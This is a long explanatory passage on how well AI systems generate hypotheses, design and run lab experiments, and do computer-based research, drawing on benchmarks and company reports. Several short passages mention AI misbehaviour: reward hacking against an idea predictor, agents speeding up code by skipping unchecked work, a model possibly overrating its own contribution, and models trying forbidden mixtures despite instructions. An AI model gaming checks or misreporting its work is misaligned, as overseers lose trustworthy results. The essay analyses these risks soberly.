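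Robin's later proposal, to improve phagocytosis by altering the cells' daily rhythm with an experimental drug called KL001, looks more original. FutureHouse (2025) says nobody had proposed the drug for macular degeneration before and that, to its knowledge, the mechanism was also new. *Nature* published the Robin paper alongside Co-Scientist's. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that Robin's treatments, too, still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

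### Can a model predict which ideas will work?

If experiments are slow, a model that could predict their results would be very valuable. Suppose agents produce 2,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, and a predictor is equally accurate on true and false ones. The biologist tests only the ones it labels true.

| Predictor's accuracy | Hypotheses left to test | True ones among them | Share that are true |
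|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 946 | 53 | 6% |
| 70% | 640 | 70 | 11% |
| 95% | 190 | 95 | 50% |

When only 5% of the hypotheses are true, a predictor with 53% accuracy is almost useless. One with 70% accuracy doubles the yield of each experiment but rejects 30 true hypotheses.

The ideation studies give a rough sense of what 2024 models could do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the accepted paper 71% of the time when shown one accepted and one rejected conference paper, both rewritten as proposals. On the new ideas in the blind comparison, the same method agreed with reviewers only 53% of the time. Neither figure measures whether an idea works, and reviewers' opinions before the ideas were carried out turned out to be a poor guide to that.

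Si and colleagues suggest training models on the outcomes of past experiments, so that they learn to predict results instead of opinions. But journals publish few failures, so a model trained on the literature would learn from too many successes. Developers might also use the predictor's scores to train the system that generates ideas. This could lead to reward hacking, where the generator learns to produce ideas that the predictor overrates. Developers could check for this by running a few real experiments on ideas that the predictor scores highly and on some that it scores poorly.

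### Recombination or discovery?

Sceptics argue that these systems only rearrange what people already know, and the bacterial case is their best evidence. A 2023 paper by Penadés's team had shown that the pieces of DNA take tails from viruses, and Co-Scientist had access to it. "Everything was already published, but in different bits," Penadés said. Maria Liakata, who studies language processing at Queen Mary University of London, told Horizons she was not surprised that an AI could combine existing information into new knowledge, and she regarded Google's study as more of a showcase.

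But Penadés's team had the same information. In 2023 they believed that the DNA could take tails only from viruses infecting the same cell, and they later discovered that it can also pick up tails floating outside. Co-Scientist did not make that assumption, perhaps only because it missed the reason for it. Even so, a hypothesis that experts overlooked is useful however the system arrived at it. Human scientists also make many discoveries by connecting known facts, and they still get credit for them.

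The second argument seems stronger to the extent that the aim is to save scientists time. A connection that would have saved a laboratory years of work is useful whether or not it counts as discovery. But the sceptics are right that these cases are weak evidence that AI can find the important questions or invent the concepts a field lacks. In all of them, people supplied a well-defined question, and the answer used concepts already in the literature.

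Recombination may also narrow the range of research if many laboratories rely on the same few models. The agent that made 4,000 attempts produced only 200 distinct ideas, and scientists who consult similar systems might all end up testing the same hypotheses. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge this risk. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compares whole collections of AI ideas with the ideas in human papers, since a set of proposals can be narrow even if each one looks good by itself. Google DeepMind's researchers describe a related trade-off, in which a system tuned for caution drifts towards what is already known and one tuned for originality makes more mistakes.

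A larger version of Peltz's comparison would answer more of these questions than further debate about what counts as a "discovery". Researchers could take a few dozen open problems, collect proposals from an AI system and from experts, add some drugs or mechanisms chosen at random, and test them all without telling the laboratory the source of each one.

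## Can AI design experiments and run them in a laboratory?

The biologist picks the one of her forty hypotheses that is closest to her original idea: salt helps in small pots because it makes seedlings close their leaf pores sooner. She now needs a plan detailed enough for an assistant or a robot to follow, and someone or something to carry it out.

An AI system connected to laboratory robots can improve a recipe over thousands of trials if it has a clear goal and a fast way to measure results. AI is much worse at deciding which experiment to do next, and it still makes basic mistakes in reading raw results. Robots can only do procedures that people have set up for them, so people still do most laboratory work by hand.

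### The decisions in a design

The biologist first decides what to vary. She can't test whether pot size matters if she uses only small pots, so she plans four groups: salted and unsalted seedlings in small pots, and the same in large ones. The unsalted plants are controls, which show what would have happened without the salt. The salted plants may survive just because they are smaller, so she also wants a control for plant size. She could give some unsalted seedlings less fertiliser so that they grow to about the size of the salted ones.

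Next she needs a sample size. If the true survival rates are *p₁* and *p₂*, then for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold, each group needs about

7.84 × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₁* − *p₂*)²

plants. For the 54% and 71% in her first experiment, that is 123 plants per group, so her groups of 100 were a little small. If salt raises survival only half as much, from 54% to 62.5%, she needs about 524.

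She also has to choose a measurement. Counting survivors would not measure the pores, so she will clip a porometer to the leaves to measure how easily water vapour escapes. She should do this first, because she can test a few dozen seedlings in about a week. If the salted plants close their pores no sooner than the others, her hypothesis is probably wrong and she has saved most of two months. She should write down beforehand that this result would count against her idea, because a disappointing result is easy to explain away afterwards.

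Current evaluations cover these decisions unevenly. Wan and Zhu (2026) say in *TwinLab-Bench* that existing benchmarks mainly test whether an agent can carry out a given analysis or choose the next measurement from a fixed list. Few let the agent design its own experiment, because someone would then have to run whatever experiment it designed. Most of the closed-loop benchmarks reviewed in *Autonomous Science Bench* (2026) use simulated measurements. *Measuring Scientific Capabilities of Language Models with a Systems Biology Dry Lab* (Duan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) also uses simulation, because real laboratory tests cost too much.

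TwinLab-Bench replaces the laboratory with a second AI agent. The agent under test can request more than 100 types of action across 52 tasks, and the second agent returns readings based on the records of real laboratories. This gives the agent under test much more freedom than choosing from a fixed list. But the more original a design is, the less likely it is that any laboratory has recorded the readings it needs.

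### Reading everyday results

OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench in November 2026. The benchmark has 100 routine tasks from wet labs, where people work with liquids, cells and chemicals. OpenAI and the enzyme-design company Ligo took the tasks from real experiments. Everyday laboratory work produces failures, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, whereas scientific papers mostly print clean images of experiments that worked. A model might receive a photograph of bacterial colonies or the readings from an instrument, and it has to interpret them, spot errors and judge whether the evidence supports a conclusion.

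According to DeepTech深科技's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available points on average when OpenAI let it reason at length, compared with 43.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a big improvement, but Astra still loses a third of the points on routine work, and a scientist relying on it would not know in advance where the mistakes were.

One task used colony PCR, a test for whether a bacterial colony carries the DNA that a scientist tried to insert. The results appear as bands on a gel. GPT-6 Astra correctly identified two patterns of bands, but it mixed up what each pattern meant and chose the wrong colony. In another task, counting colonies on a plate, it missed some colonies and counted some empty spots as colonies, and its total was about 12% too high. These errors partly cancel out, so the model made more mistakes than the total suggests. For example, if a plate had 200 colonies,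 a model could miss 16 of them, count 40 empty spots, and report 224.

OpenAI concluded that models still need to get better at interpreting images, checking controls and applying the context of an experiment. All of these skills are needed after somebody has designed the experiment.

### Choosing the next experiment

In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) tested how well agents choose a laboratory's next step. (Their benchmark is unrelated to FutureHouse's LAB-Bench.) They took 20 decisions from the records of drug discovery and genomics laboratories. For each, they gave an agent everything the laboratory knew at the time and asked it to commit to a next step. They scored the answer on 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria drawn from what the laboratory decided.

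GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The five agents did best on criteria that required them to identify what something was, such as what a measurement represented, and met 47% of these on average. They met only 21% of the criteria that required them to choose, commit or rank. Claude Opus 5.5 met the most criteria about experimental design, at 9% of 70. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

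In one task, the laboratory had four compounds that kill cells, and one of them triggered an unusually strong early signal in the NF-κB pathway. Nobody had tested whether the signal caused the cells' deaths or merely accompanied them. Four of the five agents designed the right experiment to test this but ranked it second. When the researchers added the sentence "Rank first the experiment that could tell a cause from a bystander", GPT-6 Astra's score on the task rose from 4 to 15 out of 20.

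Hints like this one reversed the model's main decision in all five tasks where the researchers tried them. Reilly and colleagues conclude that the models have the necessary knowledge but don't reliably use it. They are probably right, which means a scientist could get much more out of an agent by asking better questions. But whoever wrote the hints already knew the answer. The biologist doesn't know which hint her agent needs, and to work that out she would have to make the hardest decision herself.

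The scores may understate the agents' ability. A laboratory's actual decision is not always the best or only good one, and an agent that chose a reasonable alternative would lose points. The developer, Gamow Labs, also sells this kind of data to AI companies, so it benefits if current models look weak. Each agent tried each task only once, but the agents failed mostly on the same criteria, and all of them failed 182 of the 406, which suggests a shared weakness more than bad luck. None of LabBench's ten skill categories is specifically about sample size, so the benchmark leaves part of experimental design untested.

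Models do better when they can test a procedure and revise it based on the result. In OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), GPT-5 proposed changes to a standard procedure for copying DNA in bacteria, and over several rounds the procedure became 79 times as efficient. The goal was fixed and a single number measured success, so the model did not have to decide what was worth finding out.

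### A closed loop with numbers

An automated laboratory can run this kind of trial and revision with little human help, in what engineers call a closed loop. The model proposes a set of conditions, and software translates them into instructions for robots. The robots mix the samples, instruments measure them, and the model receives the data and proposes the next set.

Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* describes a system that OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks built to make protein more cheaply. AI designs the experiments and robots run them. Biologists usually make proteins inside living cells. In cell-free production, they take the protein-making machinery out of the cells and mix it with DNA, a source of energy, salts and other ingredients. The recipe is hard to optimise by hand because it has many ingredients,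 and changing one can alter the best amount of another.

Cell-free production suits a closed loop because nobody has to wait for cells to grow between rounds. Each reaction also fits in a tiny well on a plastic plate, so robots can run hundreds side by side. The team used a protein that glows, so an instrument could estimate how much protein each reaction had made by measuring its brightness.

GPT-5 designed the recipes. The system tested more than 36,000 of them over six rounds, DeepTech深科技 reports. A person testing 50 recipes a day would need about three working years to test that many. Under the study's conditions, the best recipe made protein for roughly 40% less per gram than the cheapest earlier method. Cheaper ingredients and higher yields both lower the cost per gram. For example, a recipe with ingredients 20% cheaper that yields a third more protein costs 40% less per gram (0.80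 / 1.33 = 0.60).

People chose the goal, the protein and the measure of success. They also prepared the reagents, loaded and unloaded the machines, and monitored the procedures. A conventional optimisation program might also have found a large saving with 36,000 trials. The project is therefore better evidence of what the whole system, including the robots, can do than of GPT-5's scientific judgement.

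Google has built a closed loop with more safeguards, described in Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality*. According to *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026), the system's software keeps a digital twin of the workbench, a constantly updated record of where the robot arm is, how much liquid each well holds and how many pipette tips remain. Before the robot moves, the software checks the plan for collisions, empty wells and containers that don't fit. It also records video and logs every action, so researchers can trace the cause of a strange result.

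These checks can catch mechanical mistakes but not scientific ones. While looking for molecules that recognise myoglobin, a muscle protein, the system seemed to have found a better one, but a control showed that the molecule did not recognise its target. The system changed its design rules and did better in the next round. Without the control, it would have spent that round refining a false lead. Google calls the system a research prototype, and scientists still review the molecules, check the plans and supervise the robot.

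### How models cope with real equipment

In November 2026 another test compared seven models on the same equipment, DeepTech深科技 reports. AI Scientists' Last Exam (AISLE) connected the models to automated laboratories in Sydney and Singapore, where they ran 4,079 physical experiments. In the main task, a model had to mix ingredients into a solution of a given colour, usually within 12 rounds. Colour is cheap and quick to measure, but the robots and instruments still introduce errors.

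The models did poorly at this. With four ingredients, 3 of 54 runs in Sydney and 15 runs in Singapore met the strict target. With eight ingredients, none of 54 runs met it. GPT-5.5 scored 90.74 for optimisation in simulation but 16.46 on real equipment. Noise in the measurements may explain some of this gap, since it would make a strict target hard for anyone to meet. Even so, a developer who had tested GPT-5.5 only in simulation would have badly overestimated its performance on real equipment.

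In some runs, the researchers secretly made the equipment start dispensing the wrong amounts partway through. Suppose a pipette starts delivering 90 microlitres when the instructions specify 100. The model's earlier results are now misleading, because the same instructions produce a different mixture. A careful chemist would repeat an old recipe, notice that the colour had changed, and discard or correct the old data.

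Claude repeated an old recipe and concluded that the system had changed, but it kept combining old and new data and recovered only in the last round. Kimi, a Chinese model, noticed the discrepancy but attributed it to noise and never recovered. Overall, 12 of the 20 runs that the fault affected got back to the target. Gemini had the best optimisation score on real equipment but did not recover in any of its three runs, so a model can evidently be good at optimising a recipe without being good at noticing a fault.

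In a separate simulated test, the models were told in advance which mixtures to avoid. None reached the target without trying a forbidden mixture. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.53 for simulated optimisation and 24.98 for safety. In a real laboratory, a forbidden mixture might give off heat or gas, so the limits should be built into the equipment's software, where the model cannot override them.

### The dispute over A-Lab

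In the colour task, the instrument measures exactly what the model is meant to achieve. In other fields, identifying a sample may require expert interpretation. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) notes that other scientists have contested claims of novelty for the most autonomous materials-making systems. The best-known case is A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California.

In November 2023, the materials scientist Gerbrand Ceder and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that A-Lab had made 41 new inorganic compounds in 17 days, out of 58 it attempted. Calculations had predicted that the compounds would be stable. Robots mixed powders, heated them in furnaces and measured the products by X-ray diffraction, in which X-rays scatter off the regular layers of atoms in a crystal and produce a pattern of peaks that helps identify it. Software compared this pattern with the one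 expected from the target compound. If the software estimated that too little of the target had formed, the system tried another recipe.

Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and their colleagues re-examined the data and concluded that A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. Their first objection was that the automated analysis was unreliable. Some of the measured patterns fit the claimed compounds so poorly that an experienced chemist would have rejected the match.

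The critics' second objection was that about two-thirds of A-Lab's successes were probably disordered materials that chemists already knew. A predicted compound may contain two metals, each with its own fixed positions in the crystal, but real crystals often have the two metals scattered at random over the same positions. The ordered and disordered versions contain the same elements in the same proportions, and their main diffraction peaks can be almost identical, though the ordered version should also produce some extra, weaker peaks.

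Ceder accepted that a person could analyse the samples better than the software had, but replied that the purpose of the work was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. This is a reasonable defence of the robots, which did choose recipes, mix powders and produce samples without a chemist at the bench. It gives weaker support to the claim to have made new compounds, because that claim depended on the analysis.

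If the software running a closed loop mistakes a familiar material for the target, it also records a success and stops trying to make the target. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that researchers need separate evaluations of whether the instruments worked and whether the scientific conclusion is valid. For a new material, that could mean having an independent crystallographer examine the samples before anyone announces a discovery.

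### Skill, time and the limits of robots

Laboratory work also relies on tacit skill, which people learn through practice and find hard to write down. A biologist, for example, can tell by touch whether a drooping seedling is dead or only wilted, and can loosen a root ball without tearing it. *AI Scientist Agents and Biosecurity* argues that AI agents are increasingly good at planning and at directing robots, but still struggle with hand skills like these, with ambiguous physical signs and with open-ended troubleshooting.

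In the AISLE results, the share of attempts that met the target fell from 86.9% to 32.9% as the models dispensed thicker resins. A technician can see a thick liquid clinging to the pipette and slow down. A model that receives only the final volume has to infer what went wrong, which is difficult because an air bubble or a blocked tip could equally cause a low reading.

Better advice would solve some of these problems. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans explain in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that language models often gave incorrect advice in one trial with novices, so a lack of hand skill was not the only barrier. Other failures have many possible causes. In *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?*, Singhal gives the example of cells that die after a scientist puts gene-editing tools into them. Textbooks explain how gene editing works, but not why a particular experiment failed. His company,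 Benchling, which sells laboratory software, has built a benchmark from thousands of real experiments to test whether models can troubleshoot and improve procedures.

The time that experiments take is harder to reduce. Zitnik notes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026) that each test in biomedicine is slow and costly and answers only part of the question. In the biologist's greenhouse, each round takes two months, so six rounds would take a year. A robot could help her grow more seedlings at once, but it wouldn't shorten a round. With so few rounds, she has to choose each experiment well, which was the weakest skill in LabBench's results.

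In *SlowLab*, Feng (2026) tested agents on simulated greenhouse experiments. Each agent had one simulated year and four greenhouse compartments to find the best climate settings for a crop. It could take measurements as the plants grew and stop a crop early. Across 48 sites, three low-cost language models ended up with settings about as good as a grower's standard ones. Bayesian optimisation, a conventional method that uses past results to estimate which settings are worth trying next, did clearly better.

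The agents planted all their compartments at the same time, waited, and replanted them all, so nothing they measured during a season changed what they planted. If they had staggered the plantings, results from one compartment could have guided the next. More expensive models might have done this, but for now a grower with a well-defined target would do better to use the optimiser.

General-purpose models have operated laboratory equipment since at least 2023, when Coscientist used GPT-4 to run chemical reactions. AISLE added a common interface through which models from different companies sent plans to laboratories that kept their own machines and control systems. A scientist without robots could in principle use such an interface to rent time on someone else's. So far, though, few professionals report a benefit in the laboratory. R&D World reports that in a survey by the Pistoia Alliance,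 a non-profit life science organisation, only 1% said AI was proving valuable in the wet lab, while 54% saw benefits for teams that prepare regulatory documents. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a similar contrast in a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT.

Cost explains part of the difference. Singhal told R&D World that about a third of experimental work is repetitive enough to automate fully in-house, and that it makes sense to send another third to an outside contractor. The rest is one-off work that may never repay the cost of automating it. Repotting the biologist's four groups of seedlings probably belongs in this last category, since she could do it by hand faster than an engineer could teach a robot to do it.

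## How much research on a computer can AI already do?

The biologist can do some of her research on a computer. She could write a small program that models a drying pot, to see whether closing the leaf pores a day earlier would save enough water to explain the extra survivors. An agent could write that program, run it for a thousand combinations of pot size and weather, and plot the results in a morning. Some fields consist almost entirely of work like this. A machine-learning researcher's experiments are programs, and most mathematicians need no equipment.

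AI systems can now do much of the research that happens on a computer if somebody sets the goal and a program can check the result. They have proved a famous conjecture open since the 1970s, and at OpenAI they finish without help nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers give them. People still make most decisions about what to work on. AI companies' code output has also grown much faster than their rate of progress.

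### Time horizons

Researchers often describe what a model can do by its *time horizon*, the length of task it completes at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, and the model may finish much sooner. A model with a 50% time horizon of 16 hours succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours.

The best-known estimates come from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and takes the geometric mean for those who succeed, so a task that takes one person two hours and another eight counts as a four-hour task. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it fits a logistic curve to the agent's results, which predicts the chance of success from the length of the task. One way to write such a curve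 is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *k* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.

If *h* is 16 hours and *k* is 1, the model has an 80% chance of success on a four-hour task, but a 99% chance only on tasks of about ten minutes. METR also publishes 80% time horizons, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* describes as more useful for deciding how much work to hand over without review. A scientist who can't check the result herself might want a 99% chance of success.

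Time horizons have grown quickly. *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic essay from June 2026, puts Claude Opus 3 at about four minutes in March 2024 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours two years later. The horizon used to double every seven months, but has recently doubled about every four. METR found that the next model, Claude Mythos Preview, could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, and said this was near the limit of what its tasks could measure. If the four-month trend has continued since April, the best models would reach about 64 hours, or eight working days, by December.

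METR has too few long tasks to measure a 16-hour horizon precisely. When METR (2026) expanded its test in January, it had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it had timed people on only five of them. Its upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times its central estimate. The tasks are also mostly software problems with clear criteria for success, and an agent can check its own work on them. A model with a 16-hour horizon on these tasks could not necessarily do two days of a biologist's work, because much of that work lacks such clear criteria.

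### Code and published results

SWE-bench, a standard programming benchmark, gives a model the code of a real software project and a real bug report, then runs the project's own tests on the model's fix. Anthropic reports that in two years, models went from solving a few percent of these problems to solving nearly all of them.

Reproducing a published result is closer to research. The CORE-Bench benchmark gives a model a paper's code and data, and the model has to rerun the analysis and get the same results. This is often tedious for people, since old code may need software that no longer installs. According to Anthropic, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the benchmark fifteen months later.

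This ability could make science more reliable, because journals could have an agent rerun the analysis in every paper that comes with code. But rerunning an analysis also reproduces its mistakes. If the biologist had mixed up the labels on two trays of seedlings, an agent with her data file would still find 71 survivors in one group and 54 in the other, and would report that her result reproduced. To find the mistake, someone would have to repeat the experiment.

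Anthropic also tests whether its models can improve a program through repeated experiments. It gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. The new model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

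Models are clearly better than people at this task over a working day. Anthropic does not say how far a person would get in a month, and it warns that the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code was. Six changes that each double the speed would make code 64 times faster, but engineers have usually already made the easy changes to a company's real training code. The result also depends on good correctness checks, because an agent can make a program very fast by leaving out work that nobody checks.

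### Proofs that a computer can check

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The conjecture dates from the late 1970s and concerns which calculations have shortcuts. In *VP ≠ VNP* (November 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called the result "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

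The conjecture concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. If the table has *a* and *b* in its first row and *c* and *d* in its second, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a table with 20 rows, the permanent is a sum of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products, and the determinant uses the same products but subtracts some of them. Yet a shortcut gives the determinant in a few thousand steps. Nobody had found a comparable shortcut for the permanent, and the new proofs show that none exists, in the sense that no method that uses only additions and multiplications over ordinary numbers can keep the number of steps below a fixed power of the table's size.

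Both proofs come with versions for the proof checker Lean, so specialists mainly need to confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture and that the proof doesn't rely on unproved assumptions. This is a much smaller job than reading the proof, because the definitions are standard. Without a Lean version, specialists might need months to decide whether to believe a long AI-written proof of such a famous conjecture.

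A checker also makes it safe to try many times. When an agent ran many comparisons on the tomato data, each one was another chance to be fooled. But Lean rejects faulty proofs, so a proof that passes after a thousand failures is as certain as one that passes on the first try. Developers can use as much computing power as they like on a search and still trust a result that passes the check.

On October 6, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model, with formal versions of many but not all of the proofs. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, because a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and revised another 14. The proof checker Lean would have rejected the step with the wrong sign.

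Lean can verify a proof, but not whether the theorem is interesting or whether a mathematical model matches reality. Most research on a computer has no equivalent automatic check. A machine-learning experiment may show that a new method raised a score, but researchers still have to judge whether the improvement was luck and whether it will hold in a larger model.

### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

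AI companies have started to publish data on how their own researchers use agents. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

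By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. This figure counts running time. If a researcher works for eight hours and has five agents that each run for five hours, the agents have worked 25 hours, or 3.1 workdays. Those hours count the same whether or not the agents find anything. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* says OpenAI has not shown that this much running time produces 3.1 times as much science. The Rundown AI reports that the figure had risen to 5.7 by October.

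Success rates are more informative. For the September post, OpenAI had an AI agent classify researchers' sessions by whether the agent used in the session had succeeded and how long a person would have needed. The success rate generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. These probably included many of the fuzzier tasks, so the results may not be a good guide to how well agents do on such tasks.

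A second post in November revised the method to count only tasks the agents finished without intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results.

| Time a person would need | Finished without help, March | Finished without help, October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates varied widely by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models and serve them to users. The second figure is surprisingly low, since programming is supposed to be what agents do best. This may be because such code has to work within a large, unfamiliar system and meet strict speed requirements, so that one mistake counts as a failure.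 Even tasks with clear criteria for success can be too hard for current agents.

OpenAI warns that the rise since March may partly reflect changes in what researchers delegate. Suppose agents always finish 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If 26% of the tasks delegated in March are easy, the success rate is 23%. If researchers then learn what agents are good at, and 72% of the tasks they delegate in October are easy, the rate doubles to 46% without any improvement in the agents.

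The bias could also hide some of the improvement, because researchers who trust their agents more might give them harder problems. OpenAI could separate these effects by giving new models a fixed sample of the tasks from March. The growth in time horizons, which METR measures on a common set of tasks, suggests that much of the improvement is real.

### How much of Anthropic's research Claude leads

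In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development on AI in August, up from under 1% in February. These percentages are shares of all such work, including work that nobody delegated.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, describes how Anthropic measured AI's role in its internal research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how staff do each kind of work, and a separate copy of Claude rated AI's part in it from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where AI works entirely by itself. At level 4, AI is considered to lead the work, doing most of a task from a broad instruction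 while a person supervises. None of the work reached level 5, but over 90% was at least a collaboration between people and AI.

Claude did the rating, and it may oversell its own work, as AI systems tend to do. The share of tasks it leads also depends on the cut-off between levels 3 and 4. If Claude's part in many tasks grew steadily and crossed that cut-off over the summer, the share would jump even though no single task had changed much. The rise from under 1% to 26% is therefore a poor guide to how fast Claude's abilities improved.

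The index also weights tasks by the time people spend on them. Suppose a researcher takes ten minutes to choose an experiment, which then takes six hours of coding and analysis. If Claude leads everything after the choice, it leads 97% of the work by this measure. But if the researcher chose the wrong experiment, all of that work may be useless.

### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has some evidence on whether Claude could make such decisions. For *When AI builds itself*, it searched records of its researchers' sessions with Claude from early 2026 and found 129 moments when the researcher had gone wrong, such as by pursuing the wrong explanation for a crash. It then showed various Claude models only the work up to each of those moments and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better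 idea.

Claude Mythos Preview won 64% of these comparisons, while Claude Opus 4.5, the best model the previous November, had won 51%. Anthropic chose moments when the researcher's decision left room for improvement, so these figures do not show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers. For another 127 moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

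If researchers go wrong at one decision in ten, the two results together imply that Claude's suggestion would be better at about 24% of all decisions (0.1 × 64% + 0.9 × 20%). A researcher who always followed Claude would do worse than one who always ignored it, unless Claude's good suggestions helped far more than its bad ones hurt. It would be much more useful to ask Claude only when something seemed wrong, but researchers often don't notice that they have gone wrong until later.

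Nobody carried out Claude's suggestions either, so the judge had to compare the actual results of the researcher's choice with a guess at what Claude's would have produced. As the ideation studies showed, an untested idea can easily look better than one whose problems have already appeared.

Claude does better when it can act on its ideas and see the results. In one case, a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little explanation. Claude changed one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging option responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two to three days. Claude's success rate on Anthropic engineers' most open-ended tasks, as rated by another Claude judge, reached 76% in May 2026,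 up 50 percentage points in six months. In April, Anthropic reported that a team of Claude agents designed and ran every experiment in a study of AI alignment, though people chose the problem and decided how to score the results.

### More code, more experiments and faster progress

Anthropic has three very different measures of how much AI has speeded up its work.

| What is measured | Increase | Compared with |
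|---|---|---|
| Code added per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times | 2024 |
| Research staff's estimate of their own output, March 2026 | 4 times | Working without AI |
| Rate at which its models improve on well-specified tasks, autumn 2026 | 1.9 times | Anthropic's historical rate |

The numbers come from different comparisons, so dividing one by another would be misleading. But the increase is smallest for the measure closest to actual progress in AI.

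Anthropic says the figure for code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Some of the extra code does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one kind of error a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but they shouldn't count as four years of progress, because Anthropic would probably never have assigned someone to them for that long.

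Thomas Kwa of METR, writing in a personal capacity, argues that if code is useful only in combination with other work, such as planning and interpreting experiments, then faster coding can increase useful output only up to a limit. Someone who spends half the day coding could at most double their useful output. So when the amount of code goes up eightfold, much of the extra code is likely to be worth less than what engineers wrote before. Code review has become a new bottleneck at Anthropic because Claude writes code faster than people can check it.

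The staff estimates come from a poll of 130 employees. People find it hard to judge how long their work would have taken without AI, and Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat less than 4 times. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that METR's own research had shown that people answer such questions poorly.

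More experiments don't bring proportionally more discoveries either. Suppose the biologist can test only the ten she likes best of her forty hypotheses, and each of those has a 20% chance of being right. She can expect two successes. If AI let her test all forty, and the other thirty each had a 3% chance, she could expect 2.9, which is 45% more discoveries from four times as many experiments. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company had much more computing power than in 2025, so it is unclear how much of the increase was due to agents.

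METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence on progress itself. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR's researchers had about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewed employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that pace, a year's worth of improvement takes a little over six months. METR thinks AI assistance probably explains most of the acceleration.

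This was not a controlled experiment, so other changes at the company may have contributed. Outsiders also can't fully check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks. If AI mainly speeds up work that a program can score, models could be improving twice as fast at such work while their research judgement improves more slowly.

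People may keep their advantage longest in judgement and ideas, but there are signs that it is shrinking. In interviews for the November post, OpenAI's researchers complained about "AI slop" and agents' poor judgement, and they credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. According to The Rundown AI, they said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights about pretraining (the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of text) for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would continue to have better ideas than AI.

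## Can AI complete a whole study, and are the results sound?

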